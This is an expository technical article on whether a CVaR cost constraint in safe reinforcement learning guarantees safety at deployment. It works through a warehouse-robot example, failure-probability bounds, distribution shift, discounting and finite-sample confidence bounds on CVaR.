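# Does a CVaR constraint on training cost guarantee safety at deployment?

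## What does a CVaR constraint on training cost require?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may do while it pursues its goal. One widely used limit applies to the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of that harm, which is the average harm over the worst few per cent of runs. Agents are often trained in a simulator but used in a warehouse or on a road, where they can meet situations that the simulator never produced. Whether the CVaR measured in training is evidence of safety in those places depends first on what the constraint requires, which is less than the word "safe" suggests.

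### Rewards, costs and budgets

A robot carrying parcels through a warehouse is an example of a reinforcement learning agent. At each time step it observes a state (its own position and speed, the racks and people nearby) and chooses an action, such as a turn or a change of speed. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, usually a neural network, and one run from a starting state to an end is an episode. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes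 later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the probabilities and has to learn from the episodes it experiences. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A designer could express harm as negative reward, say −100 for a collision. This is a weak safeguard because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if the learned estimate of future reward is wrong. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that tuning such a penalty can take too many resources, and that fixing it in advance can produce an unsafe policy or prevent the agent from learning.

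Constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps two accounts. Reward measures the task. Cost counts unsafe events, with Z for the total over one episode, and a budget d limits it. The usual problem is:

maximise E[total reward] over policies, subject to E[Z] ≤ d

where E stands for the mean over all the episodes that the policy can generate, each weighted by its probability.

The designer decides what counts as cost. In the speed-limited tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a budget of 25 for these tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A robot that speeds for 25 steps in every episode satisfies that constraint.

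### What a limit on the mean leaves out

Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10%. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25, but one episode in ten exceeds the budget fourfold. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, give a smaller example in which most episodes exceed the limit. The agent has two steps, each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but with probability 0.81 it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

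Real training runs produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, an algorithm that constrains mean cost, on a task in which a simulated robot steers around hazards with mean cost limited to 15. Over 300 test runs, the mean cost was 14.3 and the mean of the worst tenth was 141.8. Those 30 runs contributed about 14.2 of the 14.3 overall mean, so the other 270 had almost no cost. Tetteh and Fleming found a similar pattern with the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an early method for training neural networks under mean-cost limits. On one navigation task, its policies had a mean cost of 19, under a limit of 25, but the mean of the worst tenth was 139.

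A constraint on mean cost can work as intended and still allow rare episodes with very high cost. One episode of cost 15,000 and 999 episodes of zero cost have the same mean as 1,000 episodes of cost 15, so the constraint allows either both or neither. Limiting the mean can improve the tail indirectly, as *BCPPO* (2026) notes, but it does not constrain the tail directly.

### VaR and CVaR

Two measures describe the tail directly. Let α be the fraction of worst episodes that matter, for example 0.05. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed:

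VaR_α(Z) = the smallest w for which P(Z > w) ≤ α

Tangri and Calliess point out that VaR_α(Z) ≤ d is equivalent to P(Z > d) ≤ α. A VaR constraint therefore limits how often episodes exceed the budget, but not by how much. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, observe that the largest loss beyond VaR can increase greatly without changing VaR.

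CVaR is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The formula that made it practical comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over w of { w + E[(Z − w)⁺] / α }

Here w is a trial threshold on cost, and (Z − w)⁺ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds w, or zero if it doesn't. Most episodes contribute nothing to the mean of this excess, and dividing the mean by α averages the excess over only the worst fraction α of episodes. Adding w then converts that average excess back into a cost.

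Minimising over w finds VaR, so it doesn't have to be known beforehand. If w rises a little, the first term rises by the same amount, and the second falls by that amount multiplied by P(Z > w)/α. For costs that vary smoothly, these changes cancel where P(Z > w) = α, which is at VaR. At that threshold, w plus the average excess of the worst episodes equals their average cost. The expression is also convex in w, so a numerical search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, and sampled episodes are enough to approximate the expectation.

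The constrained problem then becomes:

maximise E[total reward] over policies, subject to CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d

### An example with 1,000 episodes

Suppose that of 1,000 episodes of the warehouse robot, 950 cost 0, 40 cost 10 (perhaps a scraped rack) and 10 cost 50 (a toppled one), and that, for now, these proportions are the exact probabilities. The mean cost is (400 + 500)/1,000 = 0.9. At α = 0.05, the worst fraction is the 50 episodes with nonzero cost. VaR is 0, since no more than 5% of episodes cost more than 0, and CVaR is the mean cost of those 50 episodes, (400 + 500)/50 = 18. The policy satisfies a budget of 20 even though ten episodes cost 50, because the constraint limits the average cost of the worst 50 episodes rather than the cost of each one.

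The formula gives the same answer. At w = 0, it gives 0 + 0.9/0.05 = 18. At w = 10, only the ten worst episodes exceed the threshold, each by 40, so the result is 10 + 0.4/0.05 = 18. Every threshold between 0 and 10 also gives 18, while w = 20 gives 26. Rockafellar and Uryasev allow for a range of minimizing thresholds and take VaR to be the smallest, here 0.

If the ten toppled racks cost 50,000 each, VaR would still be 0, and CVaR would jump to 10,008.

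The choice of α matters as much as the budget does:

| α | Worst episodes out of 1,000 | VaR | CVaR | Within a budget of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 9 | yes |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 18 | yes |
| 0.03 | 30 | 10 | 23.3 | no |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 50 | no |

CVaR equals the mean cost at α = 1 and approaches the largest possible cost as α shrinks towards zero (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*). So a claim that a policy satisfies a CVaR constraint is incomplete unless it specifies both α and d.

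The common shorthand for CVaR, "the average of the costs at or above VaR", works for smoothly varying costs but can fail when many episodes have the same cost. In the example at α = 0.05, it gives 0.9 instead of 18, because VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR happens to give the correct 18 at α = 0.05, but at α = 0.03 it gives 50. The correct value there is 23.3, because the worst thirty episodes are the ten that cost 50 and twenty of the forty that cost 10. Sarykalin and colleagues set out the general definition, which splits a group of equal costs when the boundary of the tail falls inside it. The minimum formula does this automatically. This matters in practice because simulated costs are often whole-number counts with many ties at zero.

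### Two conventions for α, and several for Z

Some papers use α for the tail probability and others use it for the confidence level. The formula above uses the tail probability, so α = 0.05 and the formula divides by α. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with a confidence level such as 0.95 and divide by 1 − 0.95. Two 2015 papers with Yinlam Chow as first author use different conventions. The paper with Tamar divides by α, while *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, with Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, divides by 1 − α. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixes the two within a few lines, defining CVaR through the worst α of outcomes and then giving weights that belong to the worst 1 − α.

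Confusing the two conventions for α can reverse the meaning of a result. For Yang and colleagues, α = 0.9 is nearly risk-neutral, while in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), values close to 1 are the most cautious. In the warehouse example, a reader who misread a level of 0.95 would average the worst 950 episodes and report about 0.95 instead of 18.

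Papers also differ in what they constrain. Ying and colleagues constrain the tail of total reward and have no separate cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) constrains a quantity measured at single steps, such as velocity, so its CVaR does not describe the worst episodes. Zhang and Weng compute a CVaR for each starting state and then average over starting states, which can be far more lenient than a CVaR over all episodes. If five of a hundred equally likely starting states always lead to a cost of 100 and the rest to 0, the averaged CVaR is 5, while CVaR over all episodes at α = 0.05 is 100. An algorithm may also constrain discounted cost while its evaluation adds up the full cost of each episode. For a claim about whole runs of a robot, the relevant Z is the undiscounted total cost.

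### From portfolios to policies

The constraint came from finance. VaR was already a standard measure of portfolio risk, and Sarykalin and colleagues mention its place in the Basel I and Basel II banking rules. Rockafellar and Uryasev proposed CVaR as a measure that also reflects losses beyond VaR, and tested it on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and US government bonds. Researchers began using it in risk-constrained reinforcement learning only in the 2010s. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists work by Prashanth from 2014, and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed algorithms for finite problems and proved that they converge to locally optimal policies. Yang and colleagues applied the constraint in deep reinforcement learning with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which learns to estimate the spread of future cost as well as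 its mean. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses this formulation, maximising expected reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of episode cost.

In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problem, the distribution of market returns is the same whichever portfolio the investor picks. But the distribution of episodes depends on the policy, as well as on the starting states and the dynamics of the environment. For example, a robot whose policy keeps it in wide aisles rarely encounters narrow ones.

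Let P be the distribution of episodes when the policy runs in the training environment, and Q the distribution when the same policy runs in actual use. Any difference between P and Q is distribution shift. A CVaR constraint on training cost applies to P. In finance, Sarykalin and colleagues caution that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data when the model of the tail is wrong.

### Three meanings of "unseen in training"

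People who worry about distribution shift often speak of situations the policy "never saw in training", a phrase that covers three cases needing different remedies.

A batch of training episodes may miss an event that is possible in training. If a parcel falls in front of the robot in one simulated episode out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it. The event still belongs to P and contributes to the true CVaR even when the sample lacks it.

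Or the event may be rarer in training than in use. Suppose racks topple in 1% of simulated episodes because few simulated aisles are narrow, and that in the real warehouse, where most aisles are narrow, the share is 5%. The density ratio, meaning how many times more probable an episode is in deployment than in training, is then 5 for these episodes, and CVaR at α = 0.05 is 50 in use against 18 in training. (The constraint does bear on some shifts of this kind, because CVaR equals the mean cost under a worst-case reweighting of episodes.)

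Finally, the event may be impossible in training. If the simulator contains no ramps, every state on a ramp has probability zero under P. Such states lie outside the support of P, the set of states with nonzero probability.

More episodes from the same simulator would eventually include the falling parcel, but they would not correct the share of narrow aisles or ever include a ramp.

### From a reported figure to a safety claim

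Imagine that a developer reports a CVaR of 18 at α = 0.05, under a budget of 20, and concludes that the robot is safe to use. Four separate steps lie between the figure and the conclusion:

1. From CVaR to failure probability. The constraint limits an average cost, whereas a safety claim usually concerns how often something goes badly wrong.
2. From a sample to the training distribution. The 18 came from a finite number of episodes, and the worst 5% of a thousand is only fifty. Events that are possible in training but missing from the sample, like the falling parcel, matter here.
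3. From the algorithm's estimate to the policy's real cost. During training many algorithms steer by a learned prediction of cost, and the number they push below 20 need not be the one that complete episodes would give.
4. From training conditions to deployment conditions, that is, from P to Q. The narrow aisles and the ramps belong to this step.

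## How likely is failure if the constraint holds exactly and conditions do not change?

Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot knows its CVaR exactly, and the real warehouse produces the same distribution of episodes as the simulator, so Q equals P. Only the first of the four steps from the reported figure to the safety claim then remains, which is to infer a probability of failure from an average cost. The answer depends heavily on how much cost the designer assigns to a failure.

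### Two bounds on probability

If CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, then P(Z > d) ≤ α. If a fraction α or more of episodes had costs above d, every episode in the worst fraction α would have a cost above d. Their mean cost, which is the CVaR, would then also exceed d, and the policy would violate the constraint.

Without further assumptions, α is the lowest possible limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. If 4.9% of a policy's episodes cost 20.4 and the rest cost nothing, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.049 × 20.4/0.05, or just under 20. The policy satisfies a budget of 20 but exceeds it in almost 5% of episodes.

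Much higher costs have to be rarer. Assume that costs are never negative, and let q be the probability that an episode costs at least t, for some t greater than d. By the first bound, q is less than α, so all of these episodes belong to the worst fraction α. They contribute at least qt/α to its mean, and the other episodes in it contribute at least zero. Therefore qt/α ≤ CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, which gives:

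P(Z ≥ t) ≤ αd/t, for t > d

This is Markov's inequality, the standard bound on a tail probability from a mean, applied inside the tail. A limit of d on the mean cost of all episodes would give only d/t, which is 20 times weaker at α = 0.05. (If an episode can earn a negative cost, down to −m, the same argument gives α(d + m)/(t + m).)

In the example with 1,000 episodes, the budget is 20 and α is 0.05. The first bound allows up to 5% of episodes to exceed 20, and 1% do. At t = 50, the second bound is 0.05 × 20/50 = 0.02, while the true probability of a toppled rack is 0.01. The second bound is loose because CVaR is 18 rather than 20 and because scraped racks account for 400 of the 900 units of cost in the tail. A robot that scraped nothing and toppled 20 racks in 1,000 episodes would have a CVaR of exactly 20 and would reach the second bound.

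A strict limit on mean cost can provide the same bound on high costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that for non-negative costs, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. A mean of at most 1 therefore implies a CVaR of at most 20 at α = 0.05. The CVaR constraint is more permissive, since a robot that incurs a cost of 15 in every episode satisfies it but has 15 times the permitted mean. So the advantage of CVaR over a strict mean limit is that it allows routine small costs.

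### A tighter bound from an assumed tail

Keswani and colleagues also derive a smaller limit than α on the probability of exceeding the budget. They assume that costs above VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of tail shapes in which a parameter ν sets how heavy the tail is. At ν = 0 the tail is exponential. Write u for VaR and σ for the mean excess over it, so that CVaR is u + σ. The constraint then requires d − u ≥ σ, and:

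P(Z > d) = α · exp(−(d − u)/σ) ≤ α/e

At α = 0.05, the probability of failure, α/e, is about 0.018. For heavier tails, with ν between 0 and 1, the factor 1/e becomes (1 − ν)^(1/ν), which is 0.25 at ν = 0.5.

The derivation is correct under its assumption, but the published statement needs two corrections. The main text defines ε as the fraction of outcomes in the worst tail, then gives the bound as (1 − ε)/e. At ε = 0.05 that is 0.35, seven times the limit of 0.05 that holds without any assumption. The proof in the appendix instead uses ε for the confidence level, which makes the bound α/e, as above. Both definitions give the same bound at ε = 0.5, the value used in the experiments. The theorem's strict inequality should also be non-strict, because the failure probability equals α/e when the tail is exponential and CVaR equals the budget.

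The assumption of an exponential tail is a bigger problem. The policy with 4.9% of episodes at a cost of 20.4 exceeds its budget far more often than 1.8% of the time. The assumption also fails for costs that have a maximum, such as the total cost of a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step. If the costs in the tail are spread evenly between VaR and the maximum, half of the worst episodes cost more than their mean, so the probability of exceeding the budget can be α/2. Extrapolating to catastrophes is even riskier. With an exponential tail, the warehouse robot's cost would exceed 49 in at most 0.05 × e^(−49/20), or 0.4%, of episodes, but the true figure is 1%.

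A heavier tail gives a smaller factor because it pushes CVaR further above VaR, so the policy has to lower VaR more to meet the budget. Costs then exceed the budget less often, but by more when they do.

### The price of a catastrophe

Exceeding the budget and causing a catastrophe are different events. Three scraped racks cost 30 and break a budget of 20, though nobody would call them a disaster. To say something about disasters, the designer has to choose a cost K for one. Since an episode that contains a catastrophe costs at least K, the second bound gives:

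P(catastrophe) ≤ αd/K, if K > d

If K is at or below d, the constraint does not bound the probability of failure. With a budget of 20 and a cost of 15 per toppled rack, a robot that topples one rack in every episode and does no other harm has a CVaR of 15 and satisfies the constraint.

Common benchmark settings fall into this second case. In the navigation tasks of Jung, Cho and colleagues (*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), each step in which the robot touches a forbidden object costs 1 and the limit for an episode is 15, so a robot can touch something in every episode and stay within the limit. Chen and Paternain (*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) object to limits on mean cumulative cost for this reason, and their objection also applies to CVaR whenever K ≤ d. Keswani and colleagues use a more informative setting in a driving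 simulator, where a collision or leaving the road costs 1 and the budget is 0.1. At a tail level of 0.5, a policy that met this constraint would have such an event in at most 5% of episodes.

With α = 0.05 and d = 20, αd is 1 and the bound is 1/K, so a bound of one in a million requires K = 1,000,000. If a scraped rack costs 10, one catastrophe then counts as much as 100,000 scrapes, a ratio the designer may or may not endorse. A very large K also makes CVaR hard to estimate, because the estimate then depends on events that few samples contain.

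The alternative is to give the catastrophe its own constraint, with a cost of 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. If p is its probability, the minimum formula for CVaR becomes the minimum over w between 0 and 1 of w + p(1 − w)/α. This is a straight line in w, so the minimum is at one end:

CVaR_α = min(1, p/α)

For a budget d below 1, the constraint limits the failure probability p to at most αd. A tail level of 0.05 with a budget of 0.2 means p ≤ 0.01, and so does a tail level of 0.1 with a budget of 0.1. A budget of 1 or more excludes no policies. CVaR therefore only restates a limit on p here, in a form that is awkward for training. At α = 0.05, a policy that fails 60% of the time and one that fails 10% of the time both have a CVaR of 1, so the constraint value doesn't reflect the improvement. Zhang and Weng describe a simpler constraint on the undiscounted mean of the same cost, which equals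 p.

### Repeated use

All of these bounds are per episode. If a robot has a 1% chance of failing in each episode, and episodes are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 100 episodes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 5% per episode, it is over 99%.

The risk over a given period also depends on the length of an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes training a humanoid robot in 10-second episodes, or 360 per hour. If each episode had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in an hour would be 97%, again assuming independence.

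If failures cluster, for instance on a day when items are badly stacked, the chance of at least one failure is usually lower than this calculation suggests. Whether or not failures are independent, that chance is at most the number of episodes multiplied by the probability of failure per episode. A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 episodes can therefore aim for a probability of one in a million per episode, which again means assigning a catastrophe a cost of 1,000,000.

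### Late failures

Many algorithms discount future cost, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000,000 counts for about 6,600 at step 500 and 43 at step 1,000. If the constraint applies to discounted cost, the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe within 1,000 steps rises from one in a million to about 2.3%.

Geibel and Wysotzki note in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) that discounted risk is never higher than the true probability of failure and gives more weight to failures in the near future. They suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to decide whether the policy is within its risk limit.

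Mestres and colleagues calculate the effect of discounting for a related constraint, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Without discounting, their constraint keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below a target δ. With discounting, this upper bound rises to δ multiplied by the average of γ^(−k) over the steps k of the episode. For 500 steps, the length of the humanoid's episodes, and γ = 0.99, this factor is about 30, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the probability is at most about 30%. They propose correcting for this by tightening the limit by the same factor, which makes the policy more cautious. They also found that their policies were much safer in practice than these guarantees imply.

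Another common approach is to convert a limit on the share of dangerous steps into a discounted budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this by dividing the limit by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, a limit of 10% becomes 0.1/0.01 = 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous steps occur evenly through the episode. A robot that is safe for 500 steps and dangerous for the next 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.65, far below 10, even though half of its steps are dangerous.

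### Bad starting states

A robot can have a low overall failure probability and still fail every time in one place. Suppose that 1% of episodes start in a loading bay so cramped that the robot always topples a rack there, and that it never topples one elsewhere. The overall probability is 1%, within the bound of 2% for a cost of 50, but someone who works at that bay sees a rack topple every time the robot starts there. For a starting state that accounts for a share s of episodes, the bound on the failure probability is only αd/(Ks). Here that equals 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

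Averaging a separate CVaR for each starting state, as Zhang and Weng do, weakens the bound from αd/K to d/K, the same as for a limit on mean cost. With a budget of 20 and K = 400, a policy can meet the constraint even if catastrophe is certain from 5% of starting states, whereas a limit on CVaR over all episodes would allow catastrophe in at most 0.25% of episodes. Zhang and Weng defend their definition as conservative because it is never below the CVaR of the cost averaged over starting states, but no robot incurs that averaged cost, since each run has one starting state.

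Jung and colleagues instead set their constraint at a single fixed starting state. This avoids the averaging, but a policy can satisfy the constraint and still fail from every other starting state.

### Quantile constraints

Jung and colleagues argue that a designer who wants a small probability of failure should constrain that probability directly instead of constraining CVaR. They do this by constraining VaR, which they call a quantile of cost, and so limit P(Z > d). A CVaR constraint is sufficient for the same result but stricter than necessary. In their view, the choice depends on the purpose. An insurer that sets premiums needs to know the average size of bad losses, whereas a company that builds self-driving cars needs to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident.

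In the warehouse example, the extra strictness would exclude the policy if each toppled rack cost 100 instead of 50. CVaR would rise from 18 to 28, above a budget of 20, even though the policy would still exceed 20 in only 1% of episodes. A designer who considers all costs above 20 equally unacceptable would have no reason to reject the policy, and rejecting it would lose whatever reward it would have earned.

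Tangri and Calliess also take VaR as the goal, but the constraint they enforce is stricter than CVaR. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of exceeding the budget from the mean μ and variance σ² of cost alone:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ < d

Every policy that satisfies Tangri and Calliess's constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and every policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the VaR constraint, but neither converse holds. The original warehouse policy has a mean cost of 0.9 and a variance of about 28.2, so Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the probability that its cost exceeds a budget of 20. The policy would therefore fail their constraint at α = 0.05, although its CVaR is within the budget and the true probability is 1%. Tangri and Calliess accept that their constraint rejects such policies because it is easier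 to estimate than CVaR when α is very small.

The argument for CVaR is that a quantile constraint does not penalize further harm once an episode has exceeded the budget. *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018) makes the same criticism of probabilities in general, and adds that they need not be continuous or convex. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) notes that a probability limit can produce a non-convex set of allowed solutions even when everything else in the problem is convex. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes CVaR as the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. Convexity is a strong argument for CVaR in portfolios and some control problems, but a much weaker one for neural-network policies, whose expected cost is already non-convex in the network's parameters.

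The difference is easiest to see in the largest catastrophe probability that each constraint allows, with a limit of 20 and α = 0.05 where it applies:

| Constrained quantity | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2% | 0.002% |
| VaR | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR per starting state, then averaged | 2% | 0.002% |
| CVaR over all episodes | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Under a VaR constraint, assigning a higher cost to a catastrophe does not reduce its allowed probability. To limit that probability to one in a million, the designer has to lower α to one in a million.

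A CVaR constraint can also be stated exactly as a limit on the buffered probability of exceedance. This is the fraction of episodes, counted from the worst down, whose mean cost equals the budget. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) shows that it is the inverse of CVaR. In the warehouse, the worst 40 episodes have a mean cost of (500 + 300)/40 = 20, so the buffered probability at a budget of 20 is 4%. The constraint CVaR ≤ 20 at α = 0.05 requires it to be at most 5%. The buffered probability is four times the plain probability of 1% because it also counts 30 episodes with scraped racks, which are within the budget.

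### Constraining unsafe states directly

Total cost is an indirect way to measure the risk of a failure that is simply an event, such as a collision. Chen and Paternain call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays in a given set of safe states for the whole episode. Of these definitions, this is the closest to what people usually mean by a safe robot, and it doesn't require assigning a numerical cost to a catastrophe. However, someone must define the safe set, and all violations count equally.

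The direct constraint is also hard to train with. Its signal is a single yes or no per episode. Chen and Paternain say this makes estimates of the constraint's gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, very noisy in long tasks. Mestres and colleagues report that the direct constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

The usual substitute is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that this number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it below δ keeps the probability below δ too. This limit is stricter than necessary because unsafe steps often come in runs. If a robot that leaves the safe set spends 20 steps outside it on average, a limit of 0.01 on expected unsafe steps allows it to leave in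 only 0.05% of episodes, even though the designer would have accepted 1%.

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that counts safe stretches of several steps instead of single steps. Stretches of one step give the usual substitute, and a stretch as long as the episode gives the direct constraint. With the threshold they derive, every length in between guarantees (1 − δ)-safety. Longer stretches bring the constraint closer to the one the designer wants, but make its gradient noisier.

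## How accurately can CVaR be estimated from a finite number of episodes?

The calculations so far treated the warehouse robot's CVaR of 18 as exact. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from a sample of episodes, most of which provide little information about the tail.

### The sample estimate

The usual estimate replaces the expectation in the minimum formula with an average over the recorded costs Z₁, …, Zₙ of n episodes:

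Ĉ_α = the minimum over w of { w + Σ(Zᵢ − w)⁺ / (αn) }

When αn is a whole number, this estimate is the mean of the αn largest costs. At α = 0.05, an estimate from 100 episodes is the mean of the five largest costs, and the other 95 are used only to determine which five those are.

Suppose the developer runs 100 fresh episodes of the robot, which topples a rack (cost 50) in 1% of episodes and scrapes one (cost 10) in 4%. The probability that no rack topples in the sample is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Such a sample typically contains four scraped racks, so the estimate, which averages the five highest-cost episodes, is 40/5 = 8, less than half the true value of 18. A sample with one toppled rack and four scraped ones gives 18, and one with two toppled and three scraped gives 26.

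A test on so few episodes does not reliably separate good policies from bad ones. With a CVaR budget of 20, this robot passes about 74% of the time. A worse robot that topples a rack in 2% of episodes and scrapes a rack in 4% has a true CVaR of 26 but still passes 41% of the time.

The estimate is also too low on average. For any fixed threshold w, the expression in braces has the correct mean, but the minimum picks whichever w gives the lowest value on this sample. Over many samples of 100 episodes, the estimates for the first robot average about 16.3. More episodes reduce both the bias and the scatter. The standard error is roughly 3 at 1,000 episodes and 1 at 10,000.

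No estimator can avoid the dependence on αn. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) proves that, for costs between 0 and b, the best achievable worst-case error is of order b/√(αn). The paper is mainly about privacy, but this result holds without any privacy requirement. The proof compares two distributions in which the maximum cost occurs with slightly different probabilities. A difference of order √(α/n) between these probabilities is too small to detect reliably from n episodes, but it changes CVaR by b/α times as much, which is of order b/√(αn).

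Mansouri also shows that changing one episode can move the estimate by as much as b/(αn). With n = 1,000 episodes, a maximum cost of b = 10,000 and α = 0.05, that is 200, ten times the robot's budget.

### Upper bounds for a known maximum cost

A safety claim needs an upper confidence bound on CVaR, a number computed from the sample that is at least the true CVaR with a stated probability, such as 95%. The bounds below assume that the episodes are independent and come from one fixed policy. They apply to the recorded costs of complete episodes, not to a critic's predictions.

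Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave the first widely used bound of this kind. If costs lie between 0 and b and have a continuous distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ Ĉ_α + b · √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn))

In 10,000 episodes with the example's proportions, 9,500 cost 0, 400 cost 10 and 100 cost 50. At α = 0.05 and 95% confidence, with a maximum cost of 50, the bound is 18 + 10.1 = 28.1. These costs are not continuous, but the developer can make them so by adding a tiny random number to each one, which hardly changes the CVaR.

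Thomas and Learned-Miller published another bound in 2019 that needs no continuity. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite it in a form that is easier to read. With ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and δ no greater than 0.5, it is:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · Ĉ_(α−ε), if ε < α

The proof has two steps. The first puts a confidence band around the distribution function, which gives, for each x, the share of episodes that cost at most x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is at most ε below the sample share for all x at once. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0122.

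The second step finds the worst distribution inside that band. It takes the share ε of sampled episodes with the lowest costs and assigns them all the maximum cost. No other distribution in the band has a higher probability of exceeding any given cost, so none has a higher CVaR.

In the example, this means treating about 122 of the 10,000 episodes as if they had cost b. The worst 500 then consist of these 122, the 100 toppled racks and 278 of the scraped ones. If b is 50, their mean is about 27.8, so the sample is not enough to certify that the CVaR is within a budget of 20, even though the true CVaR is.

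The same method gives a lower bound, here about 7.6, by moving a share ε of episodes from the highest costs to the lowest possible cost. This bound requires knowing only the minimum cost, which is usually zero. A developer therefore needs to know how bad the worst episode could be to prove that a policy meets its budget, but not to prove that the policy violates it.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the maximum cost and therefore performed well when a large maximum was rarely reached. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this claim. The upper bound depends on the highest possible cost, but not on the lowest. Thomas also notes that neither this bound nor Brown's is always better. As α shrinks, Brown's bound widens as 1/√α and the 2019 bound as 1/α.

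### How the maximum cost affects the bound

The 2019 bound gives these results for samples with the example's proportions, at α = 0.05 and 95% confidence:

| Episodes | Maximum cost 50 | Maximum cost 1,000 | Maximum cost 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 784 | 7,751 |
| 10,000 | 27.8 | 260 | 2,463 |
| 100,000 | 21.1 | 95 | 791 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.0 | 42 | 263 |

The columns use the same recorded costs and differ only in the highest cost that the developer can't rule out. A maximum of 1,000 is realistic for a benchmark with 1,000-step episodes and a cost of up to 1 per step. Certifying the budget of 20 takes about 240,000 episodes if the maximum is 50 and about 15 billion if it is 10,000. Below 600 episodes, ε exceeds α, so the bound equals the maximum cost. At α = 0.001, this holds up to about 1.5 million episodes.

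Some of this comes from the method, which uses a confidence band of the same width everywhere, although a sample of 10,000 episodes estimates the frequency of very rare events with much smaller absolute error than that of common ones. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a bound that uses this difference, with a main error term that shrinks when the sample CVaR is small relative to the maximum. For a policy fixed in advance, 10,000 episodes and a maximum of 10,000, it gives about 845 instead of 2,463, and certifying the budget takes about 44 million episodes instead of 15 billion. When the maximum is only 50, its larger constants make it worse, at 32.6 against 27.8.

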